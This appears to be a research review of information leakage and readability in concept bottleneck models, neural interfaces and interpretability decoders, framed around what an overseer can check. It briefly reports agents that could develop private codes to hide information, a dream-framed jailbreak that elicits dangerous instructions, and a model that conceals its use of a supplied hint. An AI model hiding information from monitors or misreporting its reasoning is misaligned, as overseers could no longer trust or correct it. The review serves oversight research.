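The quantity on the left is hard to compute, but an upper bound on it is enough for a training objective. The derivation has three steps.

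1. Add random noise with a bell-curve distribution and variance σ² to the sender's output. Each photograph then produces a spread of values around a centre μ(x), instead of a single number.
2. Pick a reference distribution for each concept value, for example a bell curve of the same width centred on a target t for all photographs with spotted wings. The information that the unit leaks can't exceed the average KL divergence between a photograph's own distribution and the reference. KL divergence measures how easily one can tell two distributions apart.
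3. For two bell curves of equal width, the KL divergence is just (μ(x) − t)²/(2σ²).

The added loss is therefore a squared error that pulls every photograph with the same concept value towards the same number, and it penalises a result above that number as much as one equally far below it. The usual concept error keeps falling as a correct answer becomes more confident, so photographs of two spotted birds can produce very different numbers as long as both are on the "yes" side.

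Suppose the target for spotted wings is 1, and the sender centres its output on 0.95 for thrushes and on 1.05 for an equal number of other spotted birds. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty is 0.0025/0.02 = 0.125 nats, so the unit leaks at most that much (0.18 bits) about which spotted birds are thrushes. If the standard deviation were 0.01, a receiver could tell the two groups apart almost every time, and the unit would leak a full bit. The penalty would also be a hundred times larger, so training would push the sender much harder to close the gap. With no noise, a receiver could read even the smallest difference, and the penalty would be infinite.

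This limit applies only if the receiver reads the noisy values. Switching off the noise after training would make small remaining differences readable again. The limit also depends on the sender reaching its targets. When the sender mistakes a plain wing for a spotted one, the value it sends is far from the correct target, so its mistakes can still leak information.

If every unit met the condition and the noise in each unit were independent, combinations of units could not leak either, because each value would depend only on its own concept. This is an advantage over leakage scores that examine one or two units at a time. The added loss also does not depend on the receiver, so an engineer could use it in sequential training, before freezing the sender, to reduce the incidental information that frozen senders otherwise carry.

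The method also makes interventions better defined. When a unit's value has no upper limit, no number obviously stands for "yes", so experimenters have to choose one. Espinosa Zarlenga, for example, used +5 for "yes" and −5 for "no". In a minimal model, the target is the natural choice, because the receiver normally gets a value near it for every photograph with that concept.

In the experiments of Almudévar and colleagues, lower leakage came with lower accuracy on the final task. This is to be expected whenever the concepts leave out something the task needs, because the leaked information was supplying it.

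Galliamov and colleagues report no such trade-off with a related method. They penalise all the information that the concept layer carries about the image, without first subtracting what the concept accounts for, and rely on the concept labels to preserve the information that should stay. Their method predicted both concepts and final answers more accurately than existing methods. Leakage fell even when they removed a large share of the concepts from training, which usually increases it. But one of their two leakage measures was the oracle impurity score, which Parisini and colleagues found to vary a lot between repeated measurements, so the size of the reduction in leakage is uncertain.

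### Yes-or-no values

Rounding each unit to yes or no is a simpler restriction, although here too the sender's mistakes can leak a little information. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022, *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*) studied why models with yes-or-no values tend to be less accurate and tried to close the accuracy gap.

They identified two causes: the concepts may not contain everything the task needs, and the sender predicts each concept separately. A sender that can't tell whether a beak is black or yellow might give each colour a probability of 50%. If the model then draws a yes or no for each concept independently, the beak will be both colours a quarter of the time and neither colour another quarter. A receiver that gets graded values can learn what two values of 0.5 mean, but a receiver trained on true labels had no examples of a beak with both colours or neither.

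The remedy is to predict the concepts one after another, with each prediction taking the earlier ones into account. If the model has drawn "yes" for a black beak, it can give a yellow beak a probability near zero. The model draws 200 complete sets of concepts for each input, runs the receiver on each set and averages the answers.

They tested this on bird photographs and on hospital records, where the task was to predict a patient's early warning score from 22 concepts such as "severe fever". The concepts were sufficient for both tasks. In the table, a model gets credit for concepts only if it predicts all of them correctly for the same input:

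| Model | Hospital, all concepts | Hospital, final answer | Birds, all concepts | Birds, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Graded, sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Graded, joint (λ = 0.1) | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Graded, joint (λ = 0.01) | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard, predicted separately | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
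| Hard, predicted in turn | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

Hard values predicted one after another gave the best final answers on the hospital records and came within one percentage point of the best on the birds. When the team corrected the concepts by hand, accuracy improved for the hard models and for the independent model with graded values. Accuracy fell quickly for the sequential and joint models, because each correction erased extra information that those models' receivers relied on.

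Havasi and colleagues attribute the graded models' low concept accuracy to leakage, but leakage can't fully explain the results on the bird photographs. The independent graded model and the first hard model both train their senders only on concept labels, yet the graded model scored 48.1% and the hard model 68.0%. The hard model trained for 150 passes through the photographs and the graded models for 60, which may account for much of the difference. On the hospital records, where both trained for 20 passes, they scored the same.

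The repeated draws also weaken the restriction. A single draw for one unit carries at most 1 bit, but the share of "yes" answers among 200 draws gives a fairly precise estimate of the sender's probability. The receiver in these experiments couldn't learn to use that share because it trained on true labels and processed each draw separately. A new receiver trained on all 200 draws at once could recover much of the graded information.

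Predicting concepts in turn also takes longer. Each pass through the hospital records took 173 seconds instead of 27, and each pass through the bird photographs took 83 instead of 51.

### Giving the extra information its own channel

When the concepts don't carry enough information for the task, no method of predicting them can supply the rest. Havasi and colleagues therefore gave the receiver a side channel of unlabelled yes-or-no units, 20 for the hospital records and 100 for the birds.

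Mahinpei and colleagues found that adding an unlabelled unit to a jointly trained model did not remove the leaked information from the labelled units. Here, the receiver instead learns from the true concept values and the sender's unlabelled outputs, so changing the sender's labelled outputs during training would not reduce the final error.

An operator can also shut off the unlabelled channel by replacing its values with the output of a small additional network trained to predict them from the concepts alone. The receiver still gets the kind of inputs it was trained on, but all its information about the particular image now comes through the concepts.

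Comparing the two modes gives an estimate of how complete the concepts are:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x).

If the concepts provide 3 bits about the final answer, and the concepts and image together provide 4, the completeness score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the image adds nothing. For birds, more detailed concepts still improved accuracy after the score had reached 1, when the team supplied the concepts' true values. A label can describe a belly that is hidden in the photograph, which helps identify the species with information the image lacks.

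When Havasi and colleagues withheld some of the concepts, the model with the channel on was about as accurate as a jointly trained model with graded values. With the channel off, it matched a hard model trained without one. On the hospital records, correcting the concepts by hand still worked as well as in a model trained on all the concepts. On the bird data, it was less effective only when the model had been trained with one or two groups of concepts. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) nevertheless lists weaker interventions and weaker interpretability among the drawbacks of side channels.

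The loss of interpretability is harder to dispute. A channel of a hundred yes-or-no units can easily carry the complete answer, so a model with such a channel may hardly use its concept units, even if they are perfectly clean.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure this reliance directly. Their sidechannel independence score is the share of inputs for which the model's answer stays the same when the channel's value is replaced with one that doesn't depend on the input. They tested five designs on celebrity photographs and on adding two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the addition task, where the concepts determine the answer and some of the receivers were flexible enough to compute it from them.

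A penalty for differences between the answers with and without the channel changed this. With the penalty, flexible receivers reached high accuracy on the digits without relying on the channel. On the celebrity photographs, a model with a linear receiver scored 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty shifted that model's largest weights for the label "young" from unlabelled units to attributes such as grey hair. It also made models respond more to corrected concepts.

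A receiver that is easy to read can depend more on the channel. Suppose a species has either spotted wings or a hooked beak, but never both. A linear receiver gives each feature a fixed number of points, so it can't express this rule, even when all its concepts are correct. It can if the channel supplies "spotted but not hooked" and "hooked but not spotted" as features. Debot and Marra therefore separate two properties that people often combine under "interpretable": whether a person can follow the receiver's calculation, and whether everything that enters the calculation has a known meaning.

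A model can have a low leakage score and still have the same problem. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the two scores of Parisini and colleagues to four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck model had a task leakage of 0.052, while an energy-based model scored 0.0017 for task leakage and zero for leakage between concepts. The energy-based model predicts the final answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so extra information in its concept units would not have improved that prediction.

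### Keeping only what several networks agree on

All these methods need a label for every permitted concept. *Distilled Representations Research Agenda*, an online proposal, suggests using fewer labels and comparing several separately trained networks. The networks are expected to encode information in the same intended way where training specifies how, but to hide other information in different ways. Keeping only what they have in common would then remove the hidden information.

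An early version of the idea concerned two AI agents that keep notes in ordinary language. Each agent learns to write notes that seem likely both to the other agent and to a saved earlier copy of itself, with a loss of

L(m) = −(ln p₁(m) + ln p₂(m)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the saved copy and the other agent give to message m. If both give a phrase a probability of 0.1, the loss is 4.6. If the phrase belongs to a private code and the other agent gives it only 0.0001, the loss is 11.5. Training the two agents together without this safeguard would help only at first, because they would eventually settle on a shared code.

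The agenda tested the principle on autoencoders that compressed strings of binary digits into half as many units. An extra loss pushed each unit to encode one digit from the first half of the string. The second half had no assigned units, but the autoencoders learned to encode it in small variations around the correct values for the first half.

The researchers trained eight such autoencoders, froze their decoders, and then trained a new encoder from scratch, passing its output to a randomly chosen decoder for each batch. Suppose one decoder maps 0.9 to "first digit 1, hidden digit 0" and another maps it to "first digit 1, hidden digit 1". The encoder's output can't depend on which decoder will receive it, so it can convey the first digit reliably but not the hidden one. The new encoder quickly learned to convey the first half of the strings. For the second half, the decoders usually did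 worse than they would have by outputting 0.5 for every digit.

The result held when the extra loss applied to fewer than one string in fifty, so the encoder was generalising from a few examples. The test was easy, though, because the encoder learned the intended part so much faster than the hidden part that stopping training early would also have worked. According to the agenda, the main risk is that separate networks might hide information in the same way. The bird experiments on unaveraged labels later showed this happening with senders that shared a pretrained network.

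### Mixing senders during training

The bird study tested mixed senders anyway, giving the receiver each set of concept values from one of two senders chosen at random. The pairs ranged from two senders with λ = 1 to one with λ = 0.1 and another with λ = 10, with and without dropout. Having to work with both senders might force the receiver to rely on the ordinary meaning of the concepts.

The mixed models did no better than ordinary joint models. At the same final-task accuracy, their accuracy fell just as much when the researcher replaced the sender's values with true concepts, even when the two senders had very different values of λ and should have hidden information differently.

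A further test suggested why. The researcher trained a small two-layer classifier to tell from the concept values alone which of two senders had produced them. Guessing would be right half the time:

| Senders | With dropout | Without dropout |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 and λ = 2 | 97.9% | 86.0% |
| Both λ = 1 | 98.1% | 82.3% |

A receiver can also identify the sender and apply a different private code to each one, so training on a mixture of senders doesn't force it to learn a shared interpretation. The tests show that receivers could do this, but not whether they did. A receiver doesn't need to distinguish between two senders whose codes are already nearly the same.

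The toy experiment avoided this problem by mixing decoders instead of senders, because an encoder can't adapt its message to a decoder that has not yet been chosen. The corresponding test for birds would be to train one sender against several frozen receivers. The researcher expected limited benefit because the sequential receiver had already worked well with unfamiliar senders.

The researcher also found the classifier's success encouraging, because if hiding information changes the concept values enough for a small network to detect, an auditor could look for that change. For example, the auditor could train a sender only on concept labels and test whether a classifier can distinguish its values from the suspect sender's. A positive result would only be a reason to look further. A classifier told the two senders with λ = 1 apart even though their codes were similar, so some of what it detected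 may have been harmless differences in how the senders make mistakes.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody knows which concepts a future task will need. A model with no concept for scales can recognise reptiles only if information about scales reaches the receiver some other way.

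The proposal is to permit such information as long as it doesn't interfere with the concepts. Suppose that each unit or group of units can be divided into a part that reports the concept, which an intervention overwrites, and a remainder R, which it leaves alone. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c). The remainder carries everything in the image that helps with the final answer and that the concepts leave out.
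- **Localisation:** what a concept contributes to the final answer is in the part that an intervention overwrites, and the model has not stored a second copy elsewhere.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that measures the final error after every concept has been set to its true value. The receiver then has c and R to work with, so the lowest error it can reach is

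H(y | c, R) = H(y | c) − I(y; R | c).

The data determine the first term on the right, so lowering the error means raising the information in R, which is the sufficiency condition. Independent training is the extreme case in which this term outweighs everything else.

The term doesn't guarantee localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that localisation seems to arise anyway because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the supplied concept values is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere. In one experiment that supports this, a network trained with the new term but without any concept error still learned to respond correctly to interventions on 22 chosen units. Those units predicted the concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, although they weren't directly trained to.

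The main experiments used bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. One model had 500 unlabelled units beside the 22 labelled ones and trained with the new term. The comparison was an independently trained model with no unlabelled units:

| | With 500 unlabelled units | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Average AUC for concepts | 0.937 | 0.939 |

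Correcting concepts by hand improved the leaky model too, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the independent model given all 22 true values. Corrections had little effect on a model with the same 500 units but without the new term. Results were similar on four other tasks, though not for every design. On animal photographs with 9 of 85 concepts, models that stored the extra information in the concept values became less accurate as corrections overwrote it.

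Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the receivers' weights by finding, for each species, the five units with the largest weights in each model. On average, the leaky model trained with the new term shared 4.3 of these units with the independent model, while the leaky model trained without it shared only 2.0. Two independent models with different random starting weights shared 4.5. This suggests that the leaky model trained with the new term uses the concepts much as a model without leakage does.

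But this comparison reveals little about the other 500 units. Many small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the unlabelled units must account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy. If switching them off reduced the model to the independent model's accuracy, at least a quarter of its answers would change. Its independence score on Debot and Marra's measure could then be at most about 74%.

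The two sides disagree about what "interpretable" should mean. Almudévar et al., Havasi et al. and Parisini et al. want the concept values to account for the answer, so they count any other influence against the model. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that critics rarely define interpretability in a testable way, and that the leaky model does as well or better on the measures they use, such as concept accuracy and response to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also considers a partial explanation useful, since experts often explain their own decisions only partly.

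Espinosa Zarlenga also argues, less convincingly, that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. Such a model may be wrong more often, but its concept values still determine its answer, so a person can trace a mistake to them. In the leaky model, a mistake may come from any of 500 units whose meaning nobody knows. A doctor who wants accurate advice and a way to correct it may reasonably prefer the leaky model, but an auditor who needs to know everything that influenced a decision can't rely on the leaky model's concepts alone.

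Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the safety concerns that leakage can make interventions much less effective when inputs differ from the training data, and that it may help a model rely on coincidental patterns, such as a species' usual background. The paper treats such shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks.

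## Reading and checking a frozen interface

An interface is of little use to an overseer who can't read it, even if it carries nothing unwanted. Some AI alignment researchers argue that interfaces are the best place to start reading a neural network. Suppose a customer orders a sculpture from a sculptor. The customer's message has to pick out one sculpture from all those the sculptor could make, and both have to interpret it the same way. If there are too many possible sculptures to number, the message has to describe parts, such as how many figures there are and what expression the first one has. "Expression of the first figure" must then mean the same thing in every order. The messages therefore have a consistent format, and anyone who works it out can read all of them.

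Two modules that divide a task between them should need a consistent format for the same reason. Decoding that format once would explain everything the modules can express in it, even if the modules themselves are hard to interpret. It would also make it easier to intervene. Changing a weight deep inside a network often has side effects, but overwriting a message in a channel that exists for communication should have predictable effects.

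The argument concerns modules that form by themselves during ordinary training, but it also recommends building them on purpose, for example by training a simple controller on top of a separate world model, as Ha and Schmidhuber did. It makes several assumptions, and freezing secures only some of them:

| Assumption | Does freezing secure it? |
|---|---|
| The system has distinct modules | No, but training them separately does |
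| A message keeps its meaning over time | Yes, if both sides are frozen and no trainable weight feeds into them |
| A value means the same thing for every input | No |
| Messages consist of parts that people can recognise | No |
| Everything the receiver gets crosses the interface | No, this depends on the connections |
| Overwriting a value has only the expected effect | No, but a frozen receiver responds the same way each time |

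Earlier examples violated two of the assumptions that are not guaranteed. An axis of the two-unit speech network changed meaning between vowels and consonants, and the vectors that encoded long texts had no consistent form.

Freezing is still useful because a decoding tool fitted to a frozen module stays valid however long engineers train the modules around it.

### Language features in a frozen model

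Sparse autoencoders, a common tool of this kind, are small networks trained on the internal values of one layer. The encoder turns each vector of these values into a list of numbers, typically 10 to 100 times as long, in which nearly every entry is zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero number by its own fixed direction and adds the results to rebuild the vector. For the word "mallard", the list might contain a 3 for a direction that responds to birds, a 2 for one that responds to water, and almost nothing else. Researchers call these directions features and label them by looking at the texts that activate them most.

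Fine-tuning the language model on pictures can shift its internal values, and the labels may no longer fit. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, avoided this by freezing both the image network, CLIP, and the language model, Gemma-2-2b-it. They trained only a linear adapter between the two, which turned each picture into 256 vectors at the start of the language model's input. On several tests, the combined system did about as well as LLaVA-v1-7B, a larger system with a fine-tuned language model.

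The sparse autoencoders were slightly mismatched to the model. They came from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on the base version of Gemma, while the team used the instruction-tuned version. Freezing prevents further mismatch but doesn't remove this one. For comparison, the team also ran text with the same content through the model.

At each layer, they measured how badly the autoencoder rebuilt the image vectors, what share of its features those vectors activated, and how often GPT-4o judged that the label of one of the three strongest features matched something in the picture. All three measurements levelled off around layer 18 of 26. Before that, the autoencoders rebuilt the image vectors poorly and used too many features, and the labels seldom matched anything in the picture.

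This complicates the argument about interfaces, because the tool worked worst on the adapter's output, and the readable values were deep inside the receiver. But the tool may have failed either because the vectors have no language-like content or because they have it in a form that was absent from the tool's training data.

### Why another method could read the early layers

Results from Krojer and colleagues support the second explanation. They compared image vectors with vectors for words in full sentences and found that 68% of the image vectors were readable. The word vectors came from about three million picture captions and were stored from several layers. An image vector counted as readable if GPT-5 judged at least one of its five closest words to be related to the part of the picture it represented. In nearly all of the nine model combinations they trained, 60% to 85% of vectors were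 readable at every layer, including the first.

The disagreement is sharpest for Llama models. With Llama-3-8B and the image network DINOv2, Krojer and colleagues could read 77% of the vectors. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the autoencoder measurements and found the same late match in two Gemma models, but no match at any layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

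Differences between the two methods probably account for much of this. Krojer and colleagues found that image vectors entering the language model most resembled the values of words in its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. An autoencoder for layer 1 is trained only on text values from that layer, so it can't recognise these vectors. The image vectors changed little through the early layers, while the values of words changed quickly. In later layers, the text values used to train an autoencoder may be more similar to the image vectors.

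The image vectors were also often 10 to 100 times as long as the text vectors. Krojer and colleagues compared only directions, so length did not affect their results, but it strongly affects an autoencoder's squared error. If a vector is ten times as long and the autoencoder rebuilds it with the same proportional error, the squared error is a hundred times as large. This reconciliation is an inference, since the studies used different models and neither applied both methods to the same one.

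The standard behind the 68% was also generous, since about a third of the matches were words for a related idea or for something elsewhere in the picture. Retraining the adapter with a different random seed changed about half of the five closest words. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the readings were related to the model's behavior.

Readability also depended on the adapter's training task. When Krojer and colleagues trained an adapter only to help answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture, the readable share fell from 72% to 38%, and the words that still matched were generic ones like "upper" and "background". The frozen networks on either side were unchanged. An overseer who has learned to read one adapter therefore can't assume another will be as readable.

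### Editing what the receiver gets

Kravets and colleagues tried to make the interface readable by adding the autoencoders' reconstruction error to the adapter's training objective, which pushed image vectors towards combinations of existing language features. The vectors then matched such combinations from the first layer in every language model they tested. With DINOv2 and the smaller Gemma model, feature labels matched the picture roughly three times as often as before. Performance fell slightly for the smaller Gemma model and improved on most tests for Llama.

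Training an interface to look readable is risky, because a good reading is no longer independent evidence. Soft prompts, after all, can do one task while their nearest words describe another. Kravets and colleagues therefore tested the features by intervention. In 100 photographs, they chose the vectors for one object and either subtracted that object's feature or added the feature of a different object. A language model then judged the new description of the picture:

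| Adapter, with DINOv2 | Edit | Worked cleanly | Worked, with invented details | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added objective | Remove object | 47 | 49 | 4 |
| Added objective | Replace object | 59 | 28 | 13 |
| Ordinary training | Remove object | 10 | 2 | 88 |
| Ordinary training | Replace object | 3 | 0 | 97 |

The features clearly affected what the language model wrote, which is better evidence than matching labels. But the edits were less clean than the argument about interfaces would lead us to expect. When an edit removed a cat from a couch, the model described a person sitting there instead.

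Results also depended heavily on the sender. With CLIP in place of DINOv2, 78 removals and 89 replacements failed despite the added objective. The vector that most strongly activated an object's feature lay on that object 93% of the time with DINOv2 and 20% with CLIP. CLIP's vectors may encode the right objects, but if the information about the cat is somewhere else, editing the vectors at the cat's location does little.

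### A list of concepts as the interface

Nobody designed CLIP or Gemma to be read. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built an interface for that purpose. Their sender reads the internal values of a frozen language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and their receiver answers questions about what that model is doing. Between the two is a short list of concepts:

1. For each token, the encoder scores the language model's layer-15 values against 32,768 learned directions, called concepts. It keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the others to zero.
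2. The decoder, a copy of the language model with a LoRA correction, gets only these scores and a question in ordinary words.
3. The encoder never gets the question, so its list has to be useful for many different ones.

Choosing 16 concepts out of 32,768 conveys at most 196 bits per token, compared with the 65,536 bits that the original 4,096 numbers could hold at 16-bit precision. Each chosen concept also has a graded score, which could carry up to 16 more bits at the same precision. The decoder might have learned to use the difference between a score of 2.1 and one of 2.4, but a person can't learn what that difference means from a description such as "explosives".

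Huang and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder jointly on web text. The encoder summarised the language model's values for 16 tokens, and the decoder predicted the next 16. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about the model's assumptions about a user, such as marital status. A separate automated process described each of the encoder's concepts from the texts that activated it most.

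The decoder did poorly on these questions when the sender was a frozen sparse autoencoder throughout, but with the jointly trained encoder it eventually did about as well as LatentQA, a similar decoder that reads all the internal values without a bottleneck.

The harder tests concerned behaviour that the language model doesn't report accurately. In one, prompts got the language model to give dangerous instructions by presenting them as part of a dream. The decoder identified the harmful request in 50% of its answers, compared with less than 30% for both LatentQA and direct questions to the model. On a more convoluted prompt, removing the bottleneck at test time more than tripled the decoder's success. The information was therefore present in the language model, but the list of 16 concepts had left it out or had not conveyed it in a form the decoder could use.

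In another test, the model had to name a large prime number, and the prompt supplied the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to describe a clever mathematical trick. The decoder revealed the hint far more often than the model did, but again worked best without the bottleneck.

### Whether the list can be trusted

The decoder can learn about a particular prompt only through the list or the question. But the descriptions may not capture how the decoder uses the concepts, because joint training rewarded useful lists, not lists that match their descriptions. In one example, the decoder had to tell whether the model assumed that a user was male. The relevant concepts had descriptions about the names "Jeff" and "Luis", so a person reading the list would also have to connect those names to the user's gender.

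Huang and colleagues used the list to audit two surprising answers. The language model refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety, but the decoder gave legal liability as the reason about half of the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, the description of one of the strongest concepts mentioned legal or formal contexts. That description also mentioned full stops and references to future events, so it only weakly supports the decoder's answer. It would help to know how often the concept appears for harmless requests and whether suppressing it changes the refusals.

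The second audit is more convincing because an intervention on the model itself supports the decoder's reading. The model often makes mistakes such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of its answers about these comparisons, and concepts related to dates were among the strongest more than 90% of the time. Meng and colleagues had earlier corrected the error by suppressing neurons related to dates in the same model.

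More training data improved the concepts' descriptions, but the gains levelled off at around 100 million tokens. When the team inserted a known concept into the model's values, ordinary sparse autoencoders produced more directly relevant features than the new encoder. Training the encoder to help its decoder therefore did not make it the best one for a person to read.

### Dividing a network into clusters

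Another way to make a system easier to read is to reduce how much its parts exchange. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) split a layer's units into fixed clusters and rewarded the network for keeping its connections inside them. Their measure, clusterability, is the share of a layer's squared weights that connect units in the same cluster. If the squared weights add up to 9 inside clusters and 1 between them, clusterability is 0.9. In a network trained without the reward, the best two-cluster division they found scored only 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division.

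They trained an image network with four clusters on CIFAR-10, then switched clusters off one at a time or left only one on. One cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, and another was for trucks. For each class, they also removed every connection the network didn't need. What remained was on average 61% larger in an ordinary network than in a clustered one. On handwritten digits, the difference averaged about 38% and ranged from 8% to 68%.

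Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on Wikipedia text. About 30% of examples needed all four clusters in the ordinary version, compared with about 1% in the clustered one.

The results show that there is less to interpret for each class, but size is only a proxy for how easy a network is to understand, and the results don't show that anyone understood it better. In the language model, the reward applied only to the feed-forward weights, so clusters could still exchange information through attention layers and the residual stream. Clustering also leaves less room for distinct features, which may matter more in larger models than in these small ones.

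### Readable patterns that do no work

A pattern can be easy to read and still contribute nothing to the answer. Latent reasoning models provide a good test of this. They feed an internal vector back in as the next input instead of writing out each step in words, so each vector is an interface between one step and the next. In earlier studies, on puzzles about following links through a graph, these vectors seemed to hold several possible paths and gradually narrow them down. On arithmetic, they seemed to contain intermediate results.

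Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained two such models, Coconut and CODI, along with control models. One control followed Coconut's training schedule but had fixed, learned filler tokens in place of the vectors that the model feeds back. It produced the same search pattern as Coconut. The researchers then removed the vectors or filler tokens at test time and measured accuracy:

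| Model | Graph puzzles | Graph puzzles, vectors removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Filler-token control | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, altered schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

On the graph puzzles, Coconut's vectors showed the search pattern, but the model hardly relied on them. It could still read the original question at every step, which provided a side channel. On arithmetic, the same design relied heavily on its vectors, while the version with the altered schedule did better without them.

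A model may have several ways to reach the same answer, so its accuracy after the reasoning vectors are removed doesn't show whether they influenced the answer when present. Aswal and colleagues therefore gave each model a different problem and replaced its internal values at chosen positions with those from the original problem. On the graph puzzles, restoring the values at the question's positions largely brought back the original output, and restoring the reasoning vectors had no effect. On arithmetic, restoring all the reasoning vectors at once had the strongest effect in three of the four models.

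All these models were small, mostly versions of GPT-2, but the lesson about method should carry over. Nobody has yet tested the readable image vectors of Krojer and colleagues or the legal concepts behind the refusals by removing them, as was done with Coconut's search pattern.

### What an overseer can check

An overseer can run several useful checks without understanding either module. One is to train one receiver on the sender's graded values and another on hard values, which are the same values rounded to yes or no, and compare how well they do. In the test with missing digits, only the receiver trained on graded values did clearly better than guessing, which exposed the leak. Some of a gap can have a cause other than leakage, since a value of 0.5 may just mean that the bird's wings are out of view. A small gap doesn't prove that the interface is free of leaks, because hard values also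 leak, though less, as Makonnen and colleagues note.

Interventions test whether the receiver uses a value as its label suggests. Parisini and colleagues define an intervention score. They replace every interface value with the true concept, measure the receiver's accuracy, and subtract it from the accuracy of an identical receiver trained on true concepts. If the two accuracies are 65% and 80%, the score is 15 percentage points. Comparing the two receivers separates the effect of leakage from errors that occur because the receiver is too simple for the task.

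According to Parisini and colleagues, poor performance under intervention always indicates leakage, but good performance doesn't rule it out. Espinosa Zarlenga's leaky model, for example, responded well to corrections that left the leaked information in place. Similarly, Debot and Marra point out that a model may respond strongly to corrected concepts even when a side channel supplies much of its answer. An overseer should therefore also change one concept at a time and check whether anything unrelated changes, as happened when a person replaced the cat.

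The overseer can use probes to look for information that should be absent, such as a photograph's background or a patient's sex. In concept models, the overseer can also test whether concepts irrelevant to the task predict its answer. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* gives the example of a model that identifies men by storing the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". A probe that succeeds on new examples proves that the information is there, but a probe that fails is much weaker evidence that it is absent. It is also a warning sign if a classifier can distinguish the sender from a sender trained only on concept labels.

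With a frozen sender, the overseer has to repeat these probes only for new kinds of input, not every time someone retrains the receiver.

The overseer can check whether any route bypasses the interface by holding all the interface's values fixed and changing the input. If the output changes, there is another route. When engineers have added a side channel on purpose, Debot and Marra's independence score measures how often the answer stays the same when that channel is switched off. They bound the sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality. With 1,000 test inputs, the true score is within 4.3 percentage points of the measured one at 95% confidence. Their worked example gives a margin of 2 points, but that margin would require about 4,600 inputs.

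Measuring the side channel matters because models can rely on it more when concepts are missing. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a design that randomly switches off parts of the side channel during training (dropout), which slows its learning and favours the concepts. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the models stopped relying mainly on concepts once about 40% of them were missing.

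### Named objects in driverless cars

Waymo's driverless cars have a readable interface of this kind, but information can also bypass it. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a perception module that combines camera, lidar and radar data. The module outputs named items, such as objects and their attributes, along with learned vectors that have no assigned meanings. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) also lists both as outputs. A second module uses the perception module's output to predict how other road users will move and to plan the car's path.

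Waymo trains the whole system with gradients that pass through the interface, so the interface isn't frozen during training. The learned vectors can also carry information that the named items lack. Waymo presents both features as advantages over a purely modular design, but they mean that an overseer may not be able to explain the car's path from the list of objects.

The list can still help catch a bad path. Waymo says the named items allow safety checks while the car is driving, and that a separate onboard layer verifies the paths its driving model proposes. A path that runs through a listed pedestrian is wrong whatever the vectors contain. But a check that relied on the list alone would miss a pedestrian the perception module failed to list.
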